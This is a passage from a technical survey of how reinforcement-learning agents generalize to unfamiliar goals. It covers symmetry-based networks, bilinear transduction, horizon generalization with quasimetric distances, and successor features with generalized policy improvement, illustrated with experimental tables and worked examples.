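Reordering a list doesn't change the coordinates in it. If all the training goals lie on the right half of a table, they still do after reordering, so a goal on the left gives φ an unfamiliar input. In Netanyahu and colleagues' experiments, a Deep Sets network failed to push objects to out-of-range goals.

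McClellan and colleagues tested this in StarCraft battles with five units per team. The units started only on the left side of the map in training and on the right in the test. The graph network in the table is permutation-equivariant, and the network in the last column is also equivariant to rotations and reflections. The table shows the share of battles won, with margins of 0.01 to 0.02.

| Units and starting side in McClellan and colleagues | Plain network | Graph network | Graph network with rotations and reflections |
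|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, left (training) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Terran, right | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Protoss, left (training) | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Protoss, right | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Zerg, left (training) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Zerg, right | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

Permutation equivariance raised the win rate on the side of the map used for training, but on the other side the graph network did about as badly as the plain one. Rotations and reflections can carry the left side of the map onto the right, and the network with these symmetries had almost as high a win rate on the untrained side.

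McClellan and colleagues deliberately gave up translation symmetry. In the network they started from, moving an agent 10 units to the right adds 10 to its movement command. An untrained agent therefore tends to move away from the origin, which makes exploration harder. To reduce this bias, they multiply the agent's position by a learned factor that is close to zero on average at the start of training. But the bias arises because the network outputs a position and the game treats it as a displacement. Subtracting the agent's current position from the output would also remove the bias, and would keep the command the same when the whole scene shifts.

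For the arm, the engineer can combine the two symmetries by giving φ each block's position relative to the gripper and each slot's position relative to its block. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about this move from absolute to relative object representations.

### New arrangements of the same number of objects

Many tests of permutation-invariant policies use more objects than training did. *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* (2026) reviews several of them. Tests with a fixed number of objects show more clearly how a policy handles new goals.

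Zhou and colleagues trained a simulated arm on two tasks with two cubes each. In the first it pushed both cubes to targets on the table, and in the second it stacked one cube on the other. The test combined these skills by having the arm push one cube to a target and then stack the other on top. An attention policy succeeded in 60% of attempts and a plain network in 5%, although the plain network had averaged over 35% on both training tasks.

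Permutation symmetry can't fully explain this result, because no reordering turns the combined task into either of the training tasks. The attention policy also applies the same weights to each cube and its subgoal, which probably makes it easier to recombine skills. Interactions between the cubes seem to matter too, since a Deep Sets policy did better on the combined task when ρ had two layers instead of one.

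Haramati and colleagues trained an agent on three cubes with random goals and tested it on adjacent goals, where placing one cube can easily displace another. Adjacent goals can also occur by chance in training, so the test mainly changes how often they appear. They compared their agent with SMORL, an earlier method that also uses attention but pursues one cube's goal at a time. When both agents received exact positions, the success rate of Haramati and colleagues' agent fell from 97.8% on random goals to 96.3% on adjacent ones, while SMORL's fell from 93.2% to 71.6%. Both methods ignore the order of the cubes, so the difference probably comes from how they handle interactions between cubes. With camera images, the success rate of Haramati and colleagues' agent fell from 91.9% to 71.0%.

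### Goals as sets of relations

A goal can also leave out coordinates. Ståhlberg and Geffner (2026), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, describe a tower of three blocks by the relations on(b₁, b₂) and on(b₂, b₃). Their graph network takes as input the relations in the current state and the goal, along with the available actions. The blocks' names serve only to identify which relations involve the same block. Renaming the blocks everywhere therefore changes the names in actions such as "put b₁ on b₂" but leaves the action values unchanged.

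Ståhlberg and Geffner use the same idea for hindsight relabeling. If the agent fails to build the requested tower but puts b₄ on b₅, their "lifted" method replaces the names in the goal with variables, finds that on(X, Y) is true for b₄ and b₅, and stores the episode as a success at on(b₄, b₅). A simpler method accepts only relations from the original goal, and the standard method uses the entire final state as the new goal.

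On 1,500 test problems, the lifted method solved 78.6%, the simpler method 82.4% and the standard one 51.0%. For each problem type, these figures are for the best of ten trained models, chosen on separate validation problems. The test problems also had more blocks than the training problems (20 to 50, compared with at most 14), so the results don't isolate the effect of new arrangements.

The lifted method helps most when the goal is a single relation that the agent rarely achieves by chance. In a maze where the agent had to reach a particular location, agents trained with the simpler method never had a successful episode in 120 hours of training, while agents trained with the lifted method solved every test maze.

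In a task about making sandwiches for children, some of whom can't eat gluten, the lifted method solved 56 of 100 problems, while the simpler method solved all 100. When none of the children had an allergy, both methods solved all 100. Ståhlberg and Geffner attribute the difficulty to episodes in which the agent uses up the gluten-free ingredients too early. Relabeling stores such an episode as a success for the children who have already eaten, so the agent never learns to avoid the mistake. They add that the simpler method has this problem too, and that its high score is largely due to choosing the best of the ten models.

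## Goals at distances never seen in training

Rotations and translations preserve distance, so they can't turn case (c), the point agent's trip from (0, 0) to (3, 0), into one of the shorter trips it has practised. Scaling, as in EquiBot, would require longer steps than the point agent can take.

An agent can reach a distant goal if it can compose that goal from familiar pieces. One method describes the goal as a training example plus a familiar difference. Another relies on the fact that the best first step toward a distant goal is also the best first step toward a nearby point on the way.

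### Filling in a table

Bilinear transduction, the method of Netanyahu and colleagues, predicts the output for a new input x by comparing it with an anchor x′ from the training data. The network receives the anchor and the difference Δ = x − x′ instead of x. If x lies outside the training range, this pair never occurred in training, but the anchor did, and the difference may have occurred with another anchor.

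Suppose a network must learn the function F(x) = x from the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the test input is 4. The test input is the anchor x′ = 2 plus the difference Δ = 2, which also separates the training inputs 1 and 3. The table lists F(Δ + x′), and training supplies every entry except the last.

| | x′ = 0 | x′ = 1 | x′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Δ = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Δ = 2 | 2 | 3 | ? |

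The missing entry could be anything unless we assume some structure. Bilinear transduction assumes that every entry is an inner product of two lists of p numbers, one depending only on the difference and the other only on the anchor:

F(Δ + x′) = φ(Δ) · ψ(x′).

A table of this form has rank at most p. For F(x) = x, p = 2 is enough, because Δ + x′ = (Δ, 1) · (1, x′). In a table of rank 2, the third column must be a fixed combination of the first two, and the top two rows show that it is twice the second minus the first. In the last row this gives 2 × 3 − 2 = 4, which is correct.

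A quadratic function has rank 3, because (Δ + x′)² = (Δ², 2Δ, 1) · (1, x′, x′²). The small table above can't determine the missing entry for such a function, since a three-by-three table has rank at most 3 whatever its last entry is. Determining it would take at least a four-by-four table with one entry missing.

### Training and choosing an anchor

In practice, two networks, φ and ψ, learn the lists of numbers. Training draws two examples xᵢ and xⱼ at random and adjusts the networks so that φ(xᵢ − xⱼ) · ψ(xⱼ) matches the correct output for xᵢ. If the output has several components, each has its own φ and ψ.

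Given a new input, the program searches for anchors whose difference from that input is within a small radius ρ of some difference between two training inputs. It picks one at random and computes the inner product. Hong and colleagues' bilinear value networks also end in an inner product but don't use anchors, and Netanyahu and colleagues note that these networks need further training on new goals.

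To imitate demonstrations, the method treats the robot's full state, including the goal, as x. It trains on pairs of demonstrations, learning to predict the action in one from the other's state at the same time step and the difference between the two states. Given a new goal, it picks a demonstration whose goal differs from the new one by an amount similar to those seen in training. It then steps through that demonstration, using each recorded state as the anchor for the robot's current state.

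The method requires inputs whose differences are meaningful. Coordinates meet this requirement, but subtracting two camera images pixel by pixel rarely gives anything useful.

### Three assumptions and a bound

Netanyahu and colleagues prove that the method extrapolates under three assumptions. The first is that the pairs of difference and anchor must form a table with four blocks, like the one above, and training must cover all the blocks except the last. A number κ measures how thin this coverage is, with larger values for thinner coverage.

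The second assumption is that the correct output really is an inner product of p numbers from each side, and that its size never exceeds some limit M. The third is that the true φ and ψ vary in all p directions within the first block. If the first two columns of the example table were identical, for instance, they would not reveal the rule for the third. A number σ measures this variation: σ² is the variation of φ in its weakest direction multiplied by that of ψ. (The main text of the paper uses the smaller of the two instead of their product, which doesn't quite match the proof in the appendix.)

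Under these assumptions, the mean squared error on the test inputs is at most

κ² (1 + 64 M⁴ / σ⁴)

times the mean squared error in training, provided that the training error is no more than σ²/(4κ).

This factor is large even in the best case. By definition, κ is at least 3, because training has to cover three blocks at once, and M² is at least pσ². The factor is therefore at least 9(1 + 64p²), which is 2,313 for rank 2 and 46,665 for rank 9. Actual errors can be far smaller than this worst-case bound, but the guarantee is only useful when the network fits its training data almost perfectly, especially if the rank is high.

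### Why polynomials are hard

Netanyahu and colleagues first tried the method on functions of a single variable. In most tests, the training inputs ranged from 20 to 40 and the test inputs lay up to 10 beyond either end. The method accurately continued a sawtooth wave and a mixture of repeating patterns. It also continued a pattern whose height grows with each repetition, on which a network with built-in translation equivariance failed. The method therefore isn't limited to symmetries an engineer could have built in.

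It did much worse on a degree-8 polynomial, with training inputs from −1 to 1 and test inputs from −1.6 to 1.6. The researchers' explanation is that periodic functions have symmetries that lead to a low rank. But rank alone can't explain the results, because a polynomial of degree n has a rank of at most n + 1, so this one has a rank of at most 9, while a sawtooth wave has no finite rank because of its sharp corners.

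A better explanation may be that extrapolating a polynomial magnifies errors. For evenly spaced points on a straight line, the next value is twice the last value minus the one before. If each known value is off by at most ε, the prediction is off by at most 3ε. For a polynomial of degree 8, the next value depends on the last nine, some multiplied by 126, and the error can reach 511ε. A periodic function repeats earlier values, so continuing it doesn't magnify errors.

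The design of the networks may also have contributed. The proof assumes that φ and ψ produce no more numbers than the true rank. If they produce more, the known entries no longer determine the missing ones. All the networks in these one-variable tests also passed their inputs through sine waves first, which suits periodic functions better than polynomials. No experiment separates these explanations.

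### One data width

If the training inputs fill an interval of width W, no two of them differ by more than W. Adding the largest difference seen in training to an anchor at the edge of the interval therefore reaches at most W past the edge. In Netanyahu and colleagues' experiments, predictions were accurate up to about W beyond the training range.

The coverage assumption becomes harder to meet well before that limit. In the example table, the training range has width 3 and the test input lies 1 beyond it. The block of four entries in the top left corner uses anchors from 0 to 1 and differences from 0 to 1, so the two spans add up to 2. In general, for a training range of width W and an input at distance e beyond it, the two spans can add up to at most W − e, because the training data must also include the largest difference combined with these anchors and the furthest anchor combined with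 these differences. Close to the limit, this block is so small that it gives very little information about the function.

For the point agent, training goals have coordinates between 0 and 1. Adding a difference seen in training to one of these goals gives coordinates between −1 and 2. An agent at (0, 0) could treat the goal (1.8, 0) as the anchor goal (0.9, 0) plus the difference (0.9, 0), even though a distance of 1.8 is longer than any trip in the square. The inputs to φ and ψ would then be familiar, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the right step, because the optimal policy has no finite rank when step length is capped.

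Case (c) is out of reach because the nearest anchor goal, (1, 0), is 2 away from (3, 0), and no two training goals differ by more than 1 in either coordinate.

### Reaching, pushing and grasping

Netanyahu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. In the reaching task, the goal's first coordinate ranged from 0 to 0.4 in training and from −0.4 to 0 in the test. The other two coordinates had the same ranges in both, 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.05 to 0.3. In the pushing task, the first coordinate ranged from 0 to 0.3 in training and from −0.3 to 0 in the test, while the second ranged from 0.5 to 0.7 in both. The networks learned from 1,000 demonstrations for these two tasks.

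In the third task, Adroit, a simulated human-like hand with 30 action components, had to pick up a ball and carry it to a goal. Both horizontal coordinates of the goal were between 0 and 0.3 in training and between −0.3 and 0 in the test. There were only 100 demonstrations.

The table shows the average final distance from the test goals. The fifth column is for an ordinary network that received the anchor and the difference together, without an inner product.

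| Task in Netanyahu and colleagues | Expert | Linear model | Plain network | Anchor and difference, plain network | Bilinear transduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Push | 0.012 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Adroit hand | 0.035 | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

A linear model did equally well on the reaching task, so that task doesn't show that the method is needed. The pushing task is much stronger evidence, because bilinear transduction came close to the expert and the version without the inner product did not. This means that having an anchor isn't enough by itself. With the Adroit hand, the method more than halved the plain network's error, but its average miss of 0.147 is about half the width of the region that contained the goals.

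These tests involve new directions more than new distances, so bilinear transduction's results on them provide little evidence about longer trips. In the reaching and pushing tasks, the gripper and the object to be pushed both started with a first coordinate of exactly 0. Every test goal is therefore the mirror image of a training goal, at the same distance from the start. An agent with a built-in reflection could in principle solve both tasks, if the arm behaves the same way on both sides. Bilinear transduction's task was harder because it had no built-in reflection.

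The averages in the table cover networks of several sizes, each trained once. Netanyahu and colleagues also trained networks of one fixed size three times. In those runs, bilinear transduction had an error of 0.022 on pushing, compared with 0.355 for the plain network, and 0.198 with the Adroit hand, compared with 0.703. The pushing result is fairly robust, but the Adroit result is not. When the inputs were first passed through sine waves, bilinear transduction kept its large advantage on pushing (0.014 against 0.113) but lost nearly all of it on the Adroit task (0.365 against 0.398).

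Another experiment compared bilinear transduction with a network equivariant to three-dimensional rotations and translations. The task was to predict where to grasp a mug, a bottle or a teapot. For mugs at unfamiliar angles, the two methods did about equally well, with errors of 0.010 for bilinear transduction and 0.009 for the equivariant network. For mugs of unfamiliar sizes, the errors were 0.004 and 0.027, respectively. The equivariant network's larger error fits the fact that rotations and translations don't change an object's size. But a plain network also had an error of 0.004 on the resized mugs, so the anchor doesn't explain bilinear transduction's advantage over the equivariant network.

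The grasping task also shows that some comparisons are unhelpful. Two mugs differ mostly in position, angle and size, whereas the difference between a mug and a teapot is much harder to interpret. When training included comparisons across all three kinds of object, the error on unfamiliar cases was 0.068. Netanyahu and colleagues then trained another network, on 600 labelled pairs, to decide which objects to compare. This reduced the error to 0.024, about as low as when training paired only objects of the same kind.

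### Anchors for an agent that drifts off its data

Choosing one anchor demonstration per trip works if there is a goal to compare. *Compositional Conservatism* (Song, Lee and Kim, 2024) adapted the method to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. Such an agent often reaches states missing from the recordings. The paper's method, COCOA, splits the current state into an anchor and a difference at every step, in both the policy and the value function.

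Comparing every state with the whole dataset would take too long, so COCOA trains a separate policy to find anchors:

1. A reverse model learns to predict the previous state from an action and the state it led to.
2. Starting from a recorded state, the reverse model runs backwards for several steps, with random actions that all point in roughly the same direction. This tends to lead out of the recorded region.
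3. Read forwards, the same steps lead back into the recorded region. The anchor-seeking policy learns to imitate them.
4. When the main agent needs an anchor, a forward model simulates a few steps of the anchor-seeking policy from the current state. The state at the end is the anchor.

Song and colleagues added COCOA to four existing algorithms and tested them on simulated running and hopping robots. The average score rose for all four, from 61.6 to 64.0, from 77.0 to 77.3, from 67.2 to 70.1 and from 70.6 to 74.8. Results on individual tasks were more mixed. The second algorithm, for example, improved on only 3 of 9.

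The choice of anchor mattered a lot. The researchers also tried a rule similar to Netanyahu and colleagues', which compared each state with a random sample of 30 recorded states. With this rule, the first algorithm's average fell from 61.6 to 48.4, well below its score without any anchors. The sample was small, though, and a larger one might have worked better.

COCOA is probably not a solution for distant goals. The robots only had to move forward, without a goal state, and the method by design keeps anchors within a few steps of the current state. Song and colleagues also pass the inner product through another small network, so the theorem about bilinear transduction no longer applies.

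### The same first step for near and far goals

The best first step from (0, 0) towards (3, 0) is also the best first step towards (0.5, 0), which lies on the way. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* builds on this observation. It defines a policy as planning-invariant if

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w),

where w is a waypoint that a planner picks for the trip from s to g. The planners of interest pick waypoints on a best path. If a policy has this property, a separate planner that breaks trips into short legs won't improve it.

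Planning invariance is useful only in an agent that already reaches nearby goals well. It does not make a policy good by itself, since an agent that moves at random and ignores its goal is perfectly planning-invariant.

An agent can get planning invariance from the way it measures distance. Let d(s, g) be the distance from s to g in terms of travel time. Stopping at a waypoint can't make a trip shorter, so

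d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

By the triangle inequality, the distance from a start to a goal is never more than the total distance through an intermediate point. The distance back may differ from the distance there, for example if one direction is uphill. A distance that satisfies the triangle inequality but may depend on direction is called a quasimetric. Some neural networks satisfy the inequality by design, whatever their weights.

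The paper's own measure of distance from a state s to a goal g compares the discounted probability of being at g when the agent starts at s with the same probability when it starts at g. In a deterministic task, this distance is essentially the number of steps from s to g multiplied by log(1/γ).

Let d(s, a, g) be the distance to g if the agent first takes action a. A greedy policy picks the action with the lowest d(s, a, g), and d(s, g) is that lowest value. Suppose w lies on a best path, so that d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g), and suppose a is the best action for reaching w. Then

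d(s, a, g) ≤ d(s, a, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g).

No action can do better than d(s, g), so a is also a best action for reaching g. If several actions are equally good for g, the policy might still choose different ones for g and w. The theorem therefore states only that some greedy policy is planning-invariant.

### From short trips to long ones

The paper defines horizon generalization to mean that if a policy is optimal on all trips shorter than some distance c, it is optimal on all trips. The proof that planning invariance leads to this works by repeatedly doubling the distance. Suppose a planning-invariant policy is optimal on all trips shorter than r, and the goal is less than 2r away. Some waypoint on a best path is less than r from the start. The policy takes the same action for the goal as for this waypoint, and that action is optimal. So the policy is optimal up to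 2r, and by the same argument up to 4r, 8r and so on. Without planning invariance, a policy could be optimal up to distance r and fail to be optimal for every goal beyond it.

The policy must be optimal on short trips everywhere, including far from the start. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* explicitly excludes states that training never covered, because handling them would require assumptions about the symmetries of the task. This exclusion applies to case (c), because two thirds of the route from (0, 0) to (3, 0) lies outside the unit square.

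If the point agent can make short trips inside the square and has translation symmetry built in, it can make the same short trips anywhere on the plane. Planning invariance can then extend these trips. Two doublings increase their length from √2 to 5.7, which is more than enough for case (c).

### A distance that levels off

The theorem claims that the doubling argument works for any quasimetric, which is too strong. Suppose the point agent measures distance by

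d(s, g) = min(|g − s|, 1).

This function satisfies the triangle inequality, and the greedy policy moves straight toward any goal less than 1 away. But if the goal is 3 away, d is 1 whichever step the agent takes, so every direction ties and the greedy policy may move away from the goal.

The proof fails at the step that chooses a waypoint. That step needs a w within the trained distance for which d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g). With the capped distance, the only such point is the agent's current position, which doesn't help the agent decide where to go. The paper avoids this problem if d is the true distance, as its definition of the greedy policy requires. But a greedy policy that uses the true distance is optimal from the start, so it would not need to generalize.

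This problem could easily arise in practice. Ziomek and colleagues showed that the outputs of networks with layer normalization tend to flatten out far from their training data. A learned distance that flattens out in this way is just like the capped distance.

Training must therefore favor larger distances as well as enforce the triangle inequality. The lengths of short trips along a route from s to g add up to an upper limit on d(s, g), and the true distance is the lowest of these limits. So the true distance is the largest of all the quasimetrics that agree with the short trips.

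In a small maze, a program can compute the distance d(s, g) from a state s to a goal g by path relaxation. It starts with a very large distance for every pair it knows nothing about, then repeatedly replaces d(s, g) with the smallest value of d(s, w) + d(w, g) over all waypoints w. A neural network has to learn these distances through training. Contrastive training may help, since it pushes apart states that do not follow one another.

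### How far trained agents get

The experiments in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* began with a maze and 3,000 random walks of 50 steps. Only 14% of the possible start-goal pairs appeared together in any walk. A greedy policy that used average travel times from these walks did worse as goals got further away. After path relaxation, the policy succeeded almost as often on distant goals as on near ones, and giving it waypoints made little difference.

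The next experiments used neural networks instead of a table of distances. The researchers compared agents by estimating η, the fraction of its success rate that an agent keeps when the distance to the goal doubles. In the maze, η was about 0.8 for a contrastive method with a quasimetric network, about 0.5 for contrastive agents that used the ordinary distance between two learned vectors, and lower for those that used a plain network to compute the distance. Agents with a higher η also tended to gain less from waypoints, as the theory predicts. But the comparison covered only five kinds of trained agent in one maze.

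The paper adds up success rates over all distances to measure an agent's total reach. If η is the same for every doubling, the total is

1 + η / (1 − 2η)

in units of the distance the agent has mastered, as long as η is below 0.5. For η = 0.1 this is 1.125. For η of 0.5 or more, the sum is infinite. This sounds better than it is, because each doubling adds a longer stretch of distance to the sum even if the agent rarely succeeds there. After five doublings, an agent with η = 0.5 reaches only 3% of its goals, and one with η = 0.8 reaches 33%.

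η was not constant in larger simulations either. A four-legged robot in a winding corridor and a humanoid robot both learned to reach goals up to 10 metres away. The table shows η for two contrastive methods, one using a quasimetric network and the other using the ordinary distance between vectors.

| Distances compared | Four-legged robot, quasimetric | Four-legged robot, ordinary | Humanoid, quasimetric | Humanoid, ordinary |
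|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 and 30 m | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 25 and 50 m | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The first row lies within the training range. In the second, the quasimetric network made a very large difference for the four-legged robot and a small one for the humanoid. In the third, even the quasimetric agents' success rate fell by about three quarters when the distance doubled, so their reach is probably finite. In a further test on open ground, agents trained on trips of up to 10 metres and were tested on trips of up to 30. No method kept its full success rate on the longer trips.

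Planning invariance can also arise without a special network. Q-learning passes value estimates from each state to the one before it, so with a finite table and enough data it eventually finds the right action for distant goals too. Part of what Q-learning must learn is built into the quasimetric network. How an agent collects its data may also matter. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2021 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which agents that used a planner while exploring did about equally well with and without it after training.

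### Goals without a useful waypoint

The doubling argument fails if the agent has not learned to reach any waypoint that leads towards the goal. Suppose a robot has practised short trips covering every part of two adjoining rooms, but has never practised going through the door between them. Any trip to the other room includes a short trip through the doorway, which the robot never learned. Path relaxation wouldn't help, because none of the known distances connect the two rooms.

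In a harder case, Yang and colleagues' arm had to slide a puck to a target beyond its reach. A nearer target doesn't work as a waypoint if the puck stops there, because the arm can't reach the puck to hit it again.

On a successful shot at a far target, the puck is still moving fast when it passes the nearer one. A waypoint there has to specify the puck's speed as well as its position, but the training goals specify only where the puck should stop. If the training shots were all fairly soft, the fast-moving states on the way to a far target never occurred in training. Translating the scene doesn't produce them either, because it changes the puck's position but not its speed.

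The agent would have to learn how the required force changes with distance, perhaps with a method like bilinear transduction. Netanyahu and colleagues tested this method on a related task, in which a robot strikes a ball to roll it to a fixed target. They varied the ball's mass instead of the distance, using masses of 60 to 130 in training and 5 to 15 in the test. Bilinear transduction had an average error of 0.149, compared with 0.469 for a plain network and 0.105 for the expert. But when sine functions were first applied to the inputs, the plain network did better, with an error of 0.151 compared with 0.256 for bilinear transduction.

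## Successor features and factored value functions

A new goal changes the rewards but not how the environment responds to the agent's actions. An agent that has learned where a policy leads can therefore calculate how much reward that policy would get for a new goal without trying it. This calculation requires no symmetry, and with a suitable reward it is exact for goals at any distance. But it only evaluates policies the agent already has, and it is possible that none of them leads to the new goal.

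### Separating rewards from dynamics

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expected reward for a step is a weighted sum of features,

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w.

The features φ describe what happens at each step, such as whether the agent picks up a red or a blue object. The weights w specify how much each event is worth for the current goal, so only w changes when the goal changes.

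Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be the features on successive steps. The value of a policy π is then

Q(s, a) = E[ φ₁ · w + γ φ₂ · w + γ² φ₃ · w + … ] = E[ φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + … ] · w = ψ(s, a) · w.

The weights are the same on every step, so they can move outside the expectation. The policy's successor features, ψ, are the expected discounted sums of each feature. Suppose ψ = (2, 0.5) for red and blue objects. The policy's value is 1.5 if red objects are worth 1 and blue ones −1, and −0.5 if red objects are worth −1 and blue ones 3. Successor features extend Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts how often a policy will visit each state.

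An agent can learn ψ in the same way as an ordinary value function, because it satisfies a Bellman equation with the features in place of the reward:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s, a, s′) + γ ψ(s′, π(s′)) ].

The formula ψ · w is exact for every w if the reward is linear in the features and the agent has learned ψ accurately. Because π is a fixed policy in both equations, the formula gives the value of an old policy for a new goal, which can be far below the value of the best policy for that goal.

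### A reward that is linear for every goal

Suppose the reward is minus the squared distance from the state to the goal. Multiplying out the square gives

−|s − g|² = −|s|² + 2 g · s − |g|².

This is a weighted sum of the features (|s|², s, 1), with weights (−1, 2g, −|g|²). In the plane, s has two coordinates, so there are four features. The goal (3, 0) from case (c) has the weights (−1, 6, 0, −9).

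This identity does not require the goal to be near the training goals. If the point agent has the successor features of the policy "walk to (1, 0) and stay", it can calculate this policy's exact return for a goal at (3, 0) or (300, 0).

Most other goal rewards lack this property. A reward given only at the goal needs a separate feature for every possible goal, because each goal puts the reward in a different place. The ordinary distance |s − g| has a kink at the goal, and no finite set of features can produce a kink at every possible g.

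### Generalized policy improvement

An agent with several stored policies can evaluate all of them for a new goal and combine them. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) picks the action

π(s) = argmax_a max_i ψᵢ(s, a) · w,

where ψᵢ contains the successor features of the i-th stored policy. In effect, the agent asks which action would be best if it had to follow one stored policy from the next step onwards. It asks again at every step, so it may never settle on any of them.

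Barreto and colleagues proved that the GPI policy is at least as good as every stored policy, from every state. Suppose the agent plans to take an action and then follow stored policy i. Reconsidering at the next state can't make the plan worse, because the agent can still choose policy i or something with a higher value. Reconsidering at every state gives the GPI policy. If the estimated values are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε / (1 − γ).

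Doing at least as well as the stored policies isn't much of an achievement if they are all bad for the new goal. A second theorem compares the GPI policy with the optimal one. If each stored policy is optimal for some old task with weights w_j, then

Q*(s, a) − Q_GPI(s, a) ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) · ( φ_max · min_j |w − w_j| + ε ),

where φ_max is the largest length of any feature vector. The proof first considers two tasks whose rewards never differ by more than δ. Their optimal values differ by at most δ / (1 − γ), and so do the values of any fixed policy. The optimal policy for the old task therefore loses at most 2δ / (1 − γ) on the new one, and GPI does at least as well. The difference in reward is (w − w_j) · φ, so δ can't exceed φ_max times the distance between the weights.

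The bound becomes looser as the new weights move away from the trained ones. With squared distance as the reward, this happens quickly, because the weights include |g|². *State2vec* (2019) notes that if all the stored tasks are very different from the new one, the GPI policy will be far from optimal. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends the bound to new tasks in which the environment's dynamics have also changed. It keeps the terms for the distance between weights and the approximation error, and adds two for the change in dynamics.

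### Two stored policies on a line of cells

A row of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, can show how GPI behaves with a new goal. At each step, the agent moves one cell left or right, or stays where it is. It has stored two policies, "go to 0 and stay" and "go to 1 and stay", and knows their successor features exactly. The new goal is cell 3, the discount factor is 0.9, and the reward is minus the squared distance from the goal to the cell the agent enters.

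The features are (s², s, 1), and the weights for the new goal are (−1, 6, −9). Suppose the agent stays at cell 3 for one step and then follows "go to 1". It enters cells 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on. The successor features are

9 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 10 = 20.7,

3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 12.9,

and 10, where each factor of 10 comes from staying in one cell forever (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). The value is −20.7 + 6 × 12.9 − 9 × 10 = −33.3.

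The same calculation gives the value of entering any cell and then following either policy.

| Cell entered next | Then "go to 0" | Then "go to 1" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −90.00 | −45.00 |
| 1 | −85.00 | −40.00 |
| 2 | −77.50 | −37.00 |
| 3 | −69.75 | −33.30 |
| 4 | −63.78 | −30.97 |
| 5 | −61.40 | −31.87 |

At each step, the agent chooses the reachable cell with the highest value in either column. From cell 1 it moves to cell 2 (−37 is better than −40) and then to cell 3, its goal. It then continues to cell 4, because that move has a value of −30.97, which is higher than the value of staying. At cell 4, staying is the best option, so the agent stops one cell past its goal.

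All the numbers in the table are correct values for plans that end with a walk back to cell 0 or cell 1. Starting that walk from cell 4 delays the arrival at cell 1 by another step. The agent never makes the walk because it chooses again at every step, but GPI doesn't account for this.

Starting from cell 1, the agent's actual return is −9.1. This is much better than the −40 it would get from "go to 1", as the first theorem guarantees, but an agent that stopped at cell 3 would get −1. The second theorem doesn't give a useful bound on the loss here. The weights for goals 1 and 3 are about 8.9 apart, and the longest feature vector has a length of about 25.5, so the bound is about 4,560, but no policy on this line can lose more than 90. An intermediate step in the proof uses the largest actual difference in reward, which lowers the bound to 240, still too high to be informative.

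If the agent had also stored "go to 2 and stay", it would stop at the goal, because staying at cell 3 would then be worth −9, more than the −9.1 for moving to cell 4. The error grows as the goal gets farther away. On a longer line with the goal at cell 10, the original two policies lead the agent to settle at cell 15.

Suppose instead that the agent earns 1 whenever it enters cell 3 and 0 otherwise. From cell 1, neither stored policy ever enters cell 3, whichever action comes first. Every action therefore has a value of 0, and the agent has no reason to move towards the goal. If it happens to reach cell 2, its action values do include the reward, so it moves to cell 3. It stays there because staying is worth 1 and moving on to cell 4 is worth 0.9. The agent now stops in the right place, which it did not do with the squared distance, but it no longer has a direction to follow until it is next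 to the goal.

Value estimates from successor features therefore generalize further than the agent's behaviour does. The agent can evaluate its stored policies for any goal on the line, but it can't reliably reach distant goals without policies that lead to them.

### Tests with objects and a simulated arm

Barreto and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal region and could collect three classes of object on the way. The value of each class changed with each of 250 successive tasks. On average, the agent earned more than twice as much reward per task as an agent with an earlier method for reusing policies. Without GPI, the agent had an early lead but ended up earning reward at about the same rate as the earlier method.

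These tasks were new but within the training range, because all the object values came from the same interval, −1 to 1. The agent also kept learning during each task, so its scores reflect both the initial benefit of the stored policies and the further training.

In the second test, a simulated arm with two joints had to move its tip to one of 12 targets. The agent trained on 4 of them for 200,000 steps each, and the other 8 were test targets. As it trained on one target, its performance improved on all the others, including the test targets.

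The agent never had to pursue the test targets in training, so in that sense they were out-of-range goals. However, the 12 features were based on the distances to all 12 targets, so at every training step the agent received the reward it would have earned for each test target. It learned to predict these rewards for its stored policies. This setup would not work for a target that the engineer hadn't listed before training. Each episode also started with the arm pointing in a random direction, so the agent probably visited much of the space around the test targets.

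The theorem cannot be used to predict which test targets should be difficult. The weights are 1 for the current target and 0 for the other 11, so the weight vectors for any two targets are exactly √2 apart, whether the targets are neighbours or on opposite sides of the arm.

### Policies for tasks the agent never received

GPI does not use any pattern in how the best policy changes from task to task. A network that takes the task as an input can learn such a pattern, but its estimates for unfamiliar tasks may be wrong. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) combines the two approaches. Its network estimates ψ(s, a, z), the successor features of the best policy for a task with weights z. The value of that policy on another task with weights w is ψ(s, a, z) · w.

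For a new task w, the agent can set z = w, which relies on the network having learned how policies vary with z. It can also set z to each training task in turn, which is ordinary GPI, or use both.

The same experience can train policies for tasks the agent was not given. Once the agent has observed the features of a step, it can calculate the reward for any weight vector z, so training can sample z at random.

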